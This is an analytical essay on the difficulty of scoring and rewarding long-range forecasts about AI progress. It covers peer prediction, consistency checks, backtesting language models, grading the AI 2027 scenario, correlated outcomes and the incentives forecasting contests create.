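If each forecaster privately receives a hint that is right 70% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula implies that six later forecasters are enough to make honesty a forecaster's best policy. This result assumes that she can mislead people only by pretending that she got the opposite hint. Real information comes in finer degrees, which makes small exaggerations harder to deter. Their more cautious bound requires 45 later forecasters to guarantee that she can't shift her expectation of the final forecast by more than 1 percentage point by misreporting, or 149 if hints are right only 60% of the time.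 For comparison, questions in Metaculus' AI tournament attracted about 25 to 100 people each.

The proof also assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and receive information that is independent given the true answer. People who forecast AI often read the same announcements and essays. Suppose ten forecasters read the same misleading report, which justifies doubling the odds of Yes once, and each treats it as new evidence. Together they double the odds ten times, which takes the forecast from 50% to 99.9%. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts but has hardly any more evidence than the first. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in their model, but they leave tests with real people to future work.

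An ordinary market settled at its own last price would be simpler, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that it is a bubble, because nothing outside the market gives the shares a value. The paper discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which the organisers settled at final prices because the replications took too long. Traders had expected the replication results to determine their payments, so their accuracy is no evidence that a market works when traders know it will settle at its own last price.

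Another proposal keeps the real outcome at the end but divides the wait into stages. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, traders in a market that opens in 2095 bet on whether the United States will have a larger economy than China in 2100. Traders in a 2090 market bet on the price the 2095 market will reach, and so on back to the present, so nobody has to wait more than five years. Each market also offers several price ranges to bet on. If the market price is 50% and a trader thinks the true probability is 52%, she can bet that the price will move into the next range, which could double her money. A normal share would give her an expected return of 4%.

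This would reduce the cost of tying up money in a 2040 question about AI. But traders at every stage except the last would be predicting other traders. If they all expected the next market to underestimate AI, they would lose money by correcting the price too early. Astral Codex Ten itself suggests the idea might be unnecessary, since anyone can already sell a long-dated share before it resolves.

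### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Some errors can be found without knowing the outcome or using a proxy for it. A consistency check tests whether a forecaster's probabilities are compatible with one another. If she gives a 30% chance that the top score on a benchmark will pass 80% by the end of 2028, but only a 20% chance that it will do so by the end of 2029, her forecasts are inconsistent, because passing by the earlier date also counts as passing by the later one.

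A trader could profit from this mistake whatever happens. He buys the 2029 contract from her at 20 cents and sells her the 2028 contract at 30 cents. He keeps the 10-cent difference if the record passes 80% by the end of 2028, because the two payouts cancel, or if it never passes 80%, because neither contract pays out. If it first passes 80% during 2029, he gains another dollar. Organisers can immediately use the guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent her forecasts are.

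The Brier score shows the same thing. Changing both forecasts to 25% improves her total score in every possible case:

| Outcome | Total for 30% and 20% | Total for 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Passes by the end of 2028 | 1.130 | 1.125 |
| Passes during 2029 | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| Not by the end of 2029 | 0.130 | 0.125 |

But the guaranteed improvement is only 0.005, far smaller than the error she could make by misjudging the speed of progress. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to every AI milestone through 2030 passes this check. Consistency checks can therefore rule out some forecasts, but they can't show which consistent forecasts are more accurate.

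Other checks compare probabilities with conditions attached. The chance that a company trains a model above a compute threshold and that the model sets a benchmark record must equal

$$P(\text{large model})\times P(\text{record}\mid\text{large model})$$

If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the large model will exist, a 60% chance of a record if it does, and a 40% chance of both, at least one of her numbers must change, because the first two imply a 30% chance of both. Organisers should check each person's forecasts this way before checking a panel's medians, which may be inconsistent even when each person's forecasts are consistent.

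Organisers can also examine how a forecast changes over time. If a forecaster starts at probability $p$ and updates correctly, the squared changes through the resolution should add up to $p(1-p)$ on average. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the expected total is 0.25. Someone who switches between 40% and 60% every month adds 0.04 each time and reaches 0.48 within a year, which suggests that she is overreacting to news. One question is weak evidence, because a forecaster who updates correctly can still exceed the average when the news happens to be surprising. The same pattern across many separate questions would be more convincing.

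### Replaying the past

Backtesting lets researchers test AI forecasters without waiting for outcomes. They give a language model only information from before a certain date, then ask it about later events whose outcomes are already known. This would be especially useful for long horizons, since a model with no knowledge after 2021 could forecast benchmark results for 2025 and be scored the same day.

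It is difficult to keep test questions from giving away their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows researchers will grade it in 2025 can work out that the answer is No, because a Yes could not be confirmed until her 100th birthday in 2026. In one published test set, at least 3.8% of the questions gave away their answers by resolving early, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

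Search engines can also return pages updated after the cut-off date, and models sometimes know about events after their official cut-off. The models may have seen people's forecasts too. Paleka and colleagues mention a Manifold question, open since 2023, on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model could match the traders' accuracy by copying their probability, which would reveal nothing about its own judgement. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which researchers could already have confirmed every possible answer. This excludes a question about 2030 that has resolved Yes early, because nobody could yet have confirmed a No.

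### Grading a scenario partway

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, raises a different problem. A scenario describes one course of events without giving each event a probability, so a proper scoring rule can't grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group instead compared how quickly various measures had moved with how quickly the scenario said they would. The basic idea is a pace ratio:

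$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{actual progress}}{\text{progress predicted by the same date}}$$

A ratio of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted. The group estimated the overall pace for 2025 at about 65% and later raised that estimate. At 65%, an event the scenario placed two years away would be about three years away.

SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software problems, shows how such a ratio works and how much it depends on the starting point. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, against an actual 74.5%. If the starting value is 62%, the best single-attempt score in December 2024, the pace was

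$$\frac{74.5-62}{85-62}=54\%$$

Starting instead from o3's 71.7%, which came from several attempts per problem, lowers the pace to 21%. Measuring progress in log-odds, which gives more weight to points near the maximum, changes the 54% to 47%. These figures illustrate the method and are not the group's own calculation. The benchmark's faulty problems may also have lowered the ratio.

The ratio also depends on when the forecast is graded. Records rise in jumps, so a grade given the week before a new model's release can be much lower than one given the week after. If the ratio is higher at a later grading, progress may have sped up, the first grading may have come just before a release, or the graders may have changed their estimates.

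The scenario's writers also decided how to grade it. They chose which measures to include, where each one started and how to interpret vague predictions, and each choice gave them a chance to make the scenario look better. They published a result that showed slower progress than they had predicted, which counts in their favour. But the grading would be more convincing if outsiders had done it under rules fixed when the scenario came out.

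Averaging the ratios creates further problems because the measures have different units and some grow exponentially. If a scenario predicts that a company's revenue will triple and it only doubles, growth is 50% of the predicted pace in dollars but 63% on a logarithmic scale. Neither figure is obviously wrong, but the logarithmic one makes more sense for something that normally grows by a percentage each year.

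An average can also hide the measure that matters most. Suppose benchmark scores rise at 100% of the predicted pace, while AI systems' ability to finish long projects improves at 30%. At the average pace of 65%, a milestone predicted to take two years would take about three. But if the milestone requires both kinds of progress and these rates continue, it will take almost seven years.

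## What a few late outcomes reveal about a forecaster

A forecaster can do well in a multi-year AI contest because she judges evidence well, because she always expects fast progress and progress happened to be fast, or because she was lucky. Most contests have too few independent outcomes to tell these explanations apart.

Suppose Erin and Farid forecast the records on four benchmarks. Erin says 70% for all four without looking at the tests, while Farid studies the tests and gives each a different probability.

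| Benchmark | Erin | Farid | Result if progress is fast | Result if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 70% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 70% | 50% |

If progress is fast, Erin wins with an average error of 12.5 points to Farid's 20. If it is slow, Farid wins with no error to Erin's average of 27.5. Farid ranks the benchmarks correctly in both cases, but when a contest covers only one period of AI progress, the winner is mostly whoever guessed the overall pace.

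The experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament may have shared Erin's general leaning, since they did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology. In the AI Digest's 2025 survey, expecting fast progress gave no clear advantage.

### Counting independent outcomes

When one breakthrough raises the scores on several benchmarks, the extra results mostly repeat the same information. The effective sample size is the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. If every pair of $n$ outcomes has correlation $r$, it is

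$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$, but a correlation of $r$ between the scores multiplies the result by $1+(n-1)r$, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7 independent outcomes, and 38 questions with a correlation of 0.2 count as 4.5. As $n$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $1/r$, so at a correlation of 0.2, a thousand questions count as slightly fewer than five independent ones.

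These correlations are assumptions, and estimating them well would require results from many separate periods of AI progress. If the true probability is 60%, it takes about 96 independent questions to tell a forecaster who always says 60% from one who always says 80%. But if the correlation between question outcomes is above about 0.01, no number of questions will be enough.

The same adjustment weakens Prieto's finding that Metaculus underestimated benchmark progress. On average, the 32 benchmark results fell at the 63rd percentile of the crowd's forecasts, 13 points above the 50th percentile expected from unbiased forecasts. That gap is 2.5 standard errors if the results are independent. With a correlation of 0.2 between results, the 32 are equivalent to only 4.4 independent ones, and the gap is slightly less than one standard error.

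Correlated outcomes distort a comparison between two forecasters most when one is more optimistic on every question, because a shared surprise then favours the same person each time. If she is more optimistic on half the questions and less on the rest, the surprise's effects largely cancel. Organisers can therefore learn more about skill by asking which of two benchmarks will improve more, since forecasters can't answer that from a general belief in fast progress.

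*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers the extreme case in which events are copies of one another, so either all of them happen or none do. The first outcome then contains all the information in the others, so no contest rule can use the extra questions to find the best forecaster.

### How strongly four AI questions favour the experts

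Experts and superforecasters in the persuasion tournament each gave probabilities for the four AI results. Multiplied together, the experts' probabilities come to about 0.2% and the superforecasters' to about 0.003%, a ratio of 65 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two groups' views of AI progress were equally likely to be right would now be 98% confident in the experts' view.

That calculation assumes the outcomes were independent. If they were in effect one event, they provide about as much evidence as a single question, for which the typical ratio is 2.8 to 1, and the same person would be only 74% confident. With a correlation of 0.5, the four outcomes would count as 1.6 independent ones, for a ratio of roughly 5 to 1.

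Multiplying a forecaster's probabilities across questions can mislead when the outcomes are correlated. For example, one forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI progress will be fast, and another gives 25%. They agree that a benchmark record will pass a certain level with probability 80% if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow. They therefore give each record a 9.8% and 21.5% chance of passing, respectively. If four records all pass, multiplying these figures favours the second forecaster by 23 to 1. But the probabilities they would give to all four passing are 4.1% and 10.2%, a ratio of only 2.5 to 1. Organisers could avoid guessing at the correlation by asking forecasters for the chance that all four pass.

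Choosing the questions after seeing the results inflates either ratio. Suppose two groups are equally good, but luck gives one of them a large lead in any given subject one time in ten. Across eight subjects, there is a 57% chance that at least one will show such a lead. Reporting only that subject would make luck look like expertise. This is less of a problem for readers who had always planned to look at the AI questions, but the subject now attracts attention partly because the results were surprising.

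### When only the top few win

A contest can also distort the forecasts themselves, even under a proper scoring rule, because contestants must outscore each other to win a prize.

Suppose two contestants forecast whether a benchmark record will pass 80%, and the better score wins. One thinks the probability is 80% and knows the other will say 90%. Her honest forecast would win only if the record falls short, so she gives it a 20% chance of winning. Saying 95% instead would raise that chance to 80%, because she would win whenever the record passes that mark. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on forecasting college basketball, openly used this kind of reasoning. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

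In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question contest to measure how much a forecaster could gain by misreporting her probabilities. She knew the true probability distribution for every question and competed with 30 others. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% she would get if all 31 were equally good. Distorting one forecast raised her chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The last two figures are the best results from many distortions they tried, so they probably overstate the gain a little. With about ten questions, the benefit of distorting a single forecast was much smaller.

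Metaculus' AI Progress tournament had up to 30 questions in a round and paid the top five, so its results were less exposed to luck than those in this simulation. But the simulated questions were unrelated, and 30 correlated AI questions may provide less evidence of skill than ten independent ones.

### Paying by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best policy if it picks the winner without any element of chance. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. For a single question with $n$ contestants, contestant $i$ wins with probability

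$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\left(R_i-\bar R_{-i}\right)$$

Here $R_i$ is one minus contestant $i$'s Brier score, and $\bar R_{-i}$ is the average for everyone else. Suppose three people forecast 90%, 60% and 30%. If the event happens, their chances of winning the prize are 44%, 36% and 20%. If it doesn't, their chances are 14%, 36% and 50%. A contestant cannot change the other people's scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, and she does that by reporting the probability she believes.

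When there are several questions, the organisers average each contestant's probability of winning across them and use the averages to draw one winner. This gives contestants a reason to report their true beliefs even when the outcomes are correlated, but it is bad at identifying the best forecaster. No contestant's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of contestants, so in a contest with 100 people even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time.

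Another version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win, but the number needed can be very large. Suppose one of 100 contestants has an average Brier score 0.1 better than all the others, which is a big advantage. She wins each lottery with probability 1.1%, against 1.0% for each rival, and her expected lead over any one rival reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 80,000 questions.

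This version guarantees honesty only if contestants believe they can learn nothing about one question from news about another. AI benchmark questions clearly fail this condition. The lotteries also require a scoring rule with a worst possible score, which rules out the log score that Metaculus uses.

### Honesty with many questions

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that honesty isn't always the best way to win an ordinary forecasting contest, even one with many questions. Forecasters have often assumed that enough questions make honesty the best strategy, because luck evens out. In the paper's counterexample, one contestant knows the true probability of every event, while her rivals know nothing and forecast 50% each time. She can improve her chance of winning by moving all her forecasts halfway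 towards 50%. For instance, if there are at least 32 events and each is 90% likely, she is more likely to win by forecasting 70% than 90%.

She does this because she is already far ahead and wants to protect her lead. If she says 90% for each of 100 events, she beats rivals who say 50% as long as no more than 29 events fail to happen. If she says 70%, she still beats them with up to 39 failures. She expects only about ten failures, so saying 70% makes her average score worse, but it also makes her harder to overtake.

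The counterexample disproves the general claim, but it doesn't show that the incentive to hedge is large. With 32 independent events and rivals who say 50%, an honest forecaster already wins about 99.9% of the time. Hedging could matter more for AI questions, because a single surprise can make many forecasts wrong at once. If 35 of 100 events failed for a common reason, an honest forecaster would lose where a hedger would still win.

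Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are closely matched and sufficiently uncertain about each other's forecasts and the outcomes. They expect exaggeration to return when there are several strong rivals, because each has to beat the best of the others. They conjecture that the best forecaster still usually wins, but even then the contest can publish misleading probabilities. Revealing less on the leaderboard, which is one of their suggestions, would be awkward in a multi-year contest because yearly results help forecasters learn, though they also show who needs to gamble and who should play safe.

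### Other ways to gain points

Sempere and Lawsen also describe incentives that affect people who never misstate a probability. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability is between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the probability exactly, because she can expect answering to worsen her average. Questions about the distant future of AI often fall in this range.

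Relative scores can encourage copying instead. If two people say 40% and 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20. Someone who copies the average forecast, 60%, scores 0.16, which is better than their average, without knowing anything about the subject. In 2021 one of the two researchers, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought that a new user could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community median on every question. Metaculus has since changed its scoring. Copying also makes a crowd look larger than it is, and slows its response to news if the copiers don't return to update their forecasts.

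Prizes also discourage people from sharing evidence. According to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Metaculus began requiring at least three comments from each contestant after the first round of its AI tournament. One top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less over time, especially when there was prize money. Rewarding a group for its combined accuracy would remove members' reason to keep evidence from each other, but it would reveal less about each member.

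### What the wait adds

A distant prize is worth very little to most contestants. Suppose a contest will pay $1,000 in five years to one of 50 equally matched people. Each can expect $20 on average, worth about $16 today at 5% interest, or roughly 50 cents a question for 30 questions. The prize gives them little reason to work hard, though they may do so out of interest or for their reputation.

A leading forecaster on the site CSET-Foretell was predicting whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook before January 2025. A Yes could earn him many points soon, but a No would come years later, when, he wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". This is the impatience that Hoga and Lehmann described, and it gave him a reason to overstate the chance of a lawsuit.

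Forecasters also drop out, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose everyone in a contest is equally skilled, but the half with worse first-year scores quit. The first-year scores of those who stay will average about 0.8 standard deviations better than the whole group's through luck alone. To avoid mistaking this for skill, organisers should keep the scores of people who quit and judge those who stay on later questions.

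Records can also disappear or become unreliable, as Metaculus' conflicting answers on training compute show. If nobody preserves the original forecasts, question wording and data, a later researcher may be unable to repeat or correct the scoring.

### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

AI forecasting is too young to have a long record, so researchers have looked for one elsewhere. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them.

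Many forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others were precise but still hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two available sources gave different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

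Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Muehlhauser usually had no simple forecast to compare their predictions with, so he could not tell whether a correct prediction had been difficult. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies had ever checked their forecasts.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a new assessment of more than 400 old forecasts, but it caused further problems by treating every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1978 forecast predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the assessment marked the forecast wrong because the figure had already reached 55% in 1985. A future scorer could make the same mistake with an AI forecast by treating a prediction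 of a benchmark score on a fixed date as a prediction of when a model would first reach it.

### Political forecasts over five to 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected a much better record in his Expert Political Judgment project, which began in the 1980s. His 2005 results compared forecasts one or two years ahead with longer-range ones, mostly three to five years ahead. The table converts the scores that Muehlhauser quotes into approximate percentages.

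| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

Experts became slightly less accurate at the longer horizon, and non-experts barely changed. People often cite this project for the claim that expert accuracy falls towards chance after five years, but Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had expected. Accuracy was already low at the shorter horizon, which left little room for it to fall.

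The 25-year forecasts Tetlock collected in 1997 came due in 2022, while some others from that year, about nuclear war, run as far as 2097. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which national borders would change, at horizons of five, ten and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts.

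This is evidence that some 25-year forecasts contain useful knowledge, but the test was deliberately favourable because Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that change in only 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. AI benchmarks can change much faster, as when the MATH record rose from 7% to about 95% in less than four years. The researchers also acknowledge small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a schedule that gave participants little time to think.

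They then tested how much the result depended on particular events. The experts' advantage grew when the forecasts were scored as though Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when they were scored as though a nuclear war had occurred. One event that nearly happened, or nearly didn't, can therefore change a verdict on 25 years of forecasts. Organizers of AI forecasting contests could run the same check by testing whether the ranking would change if a laboratory had released one important model a few months later.

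A good long-range score can also come from two mistakes that cancel out. If an event has a constant probability $f$ in each of $T$ equal periods, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, the chance that it happens at least once is 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Suppose a forecaster wrongly gives 30% for the first five years. Applying that rate consistently would give 83% for 25 years. If she instead raises her forecast only to 40%, because she pays too little attention to the longer period, her 25-year forecast is almost exactly right. Comparing her forecasts at all three horizons would reveal both mistakes.

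### Forecasts up to 100 years ahead

Metaculus built this kind of comparison into a tournament it launched in 2022 with Our World in Data. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, people forecast 30 measures, including global investment in AI, life expectancy and CO₂ emissions. They predicted each measure's value one, three, ten, 30 and 100 years ahead, so a scorer can follow the same quantity from 2023 to 2122.

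That makes 150 answers, but the five answers for one measure are closely related. If their correlation is 0.5, those five carry about as much information as 1.7 independent answers, and all 150 carry about as much as 50, even if the 30 measures are unrelated. Most of the answers are decades away, so anyone judging today's forecasters has far fewer to use.

Metaculus set aside $8,000 of the $20,000 in prizes for the 2023 questions and $8,000 for the 2025 questions. The remaining $4,000 rewarded written analysis of the three longer horizons. This let Metaculus pay people within a few years, but someone who writes a persuasive analysis of 2052 may turn out to be wrong.

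Participation was lower than the crowd expected. In Metaculus' *How many forecasters will predict on at least half the questions?* (2022), the median forecast for one part of the tournament was 59 people, but the actual number was 39. In the other four parts, which presumably covered the other horizons, it was between 18 and 29. The first ten-year answers are due in 2032, and forecasts on those questions could not win a prize for accuracy.
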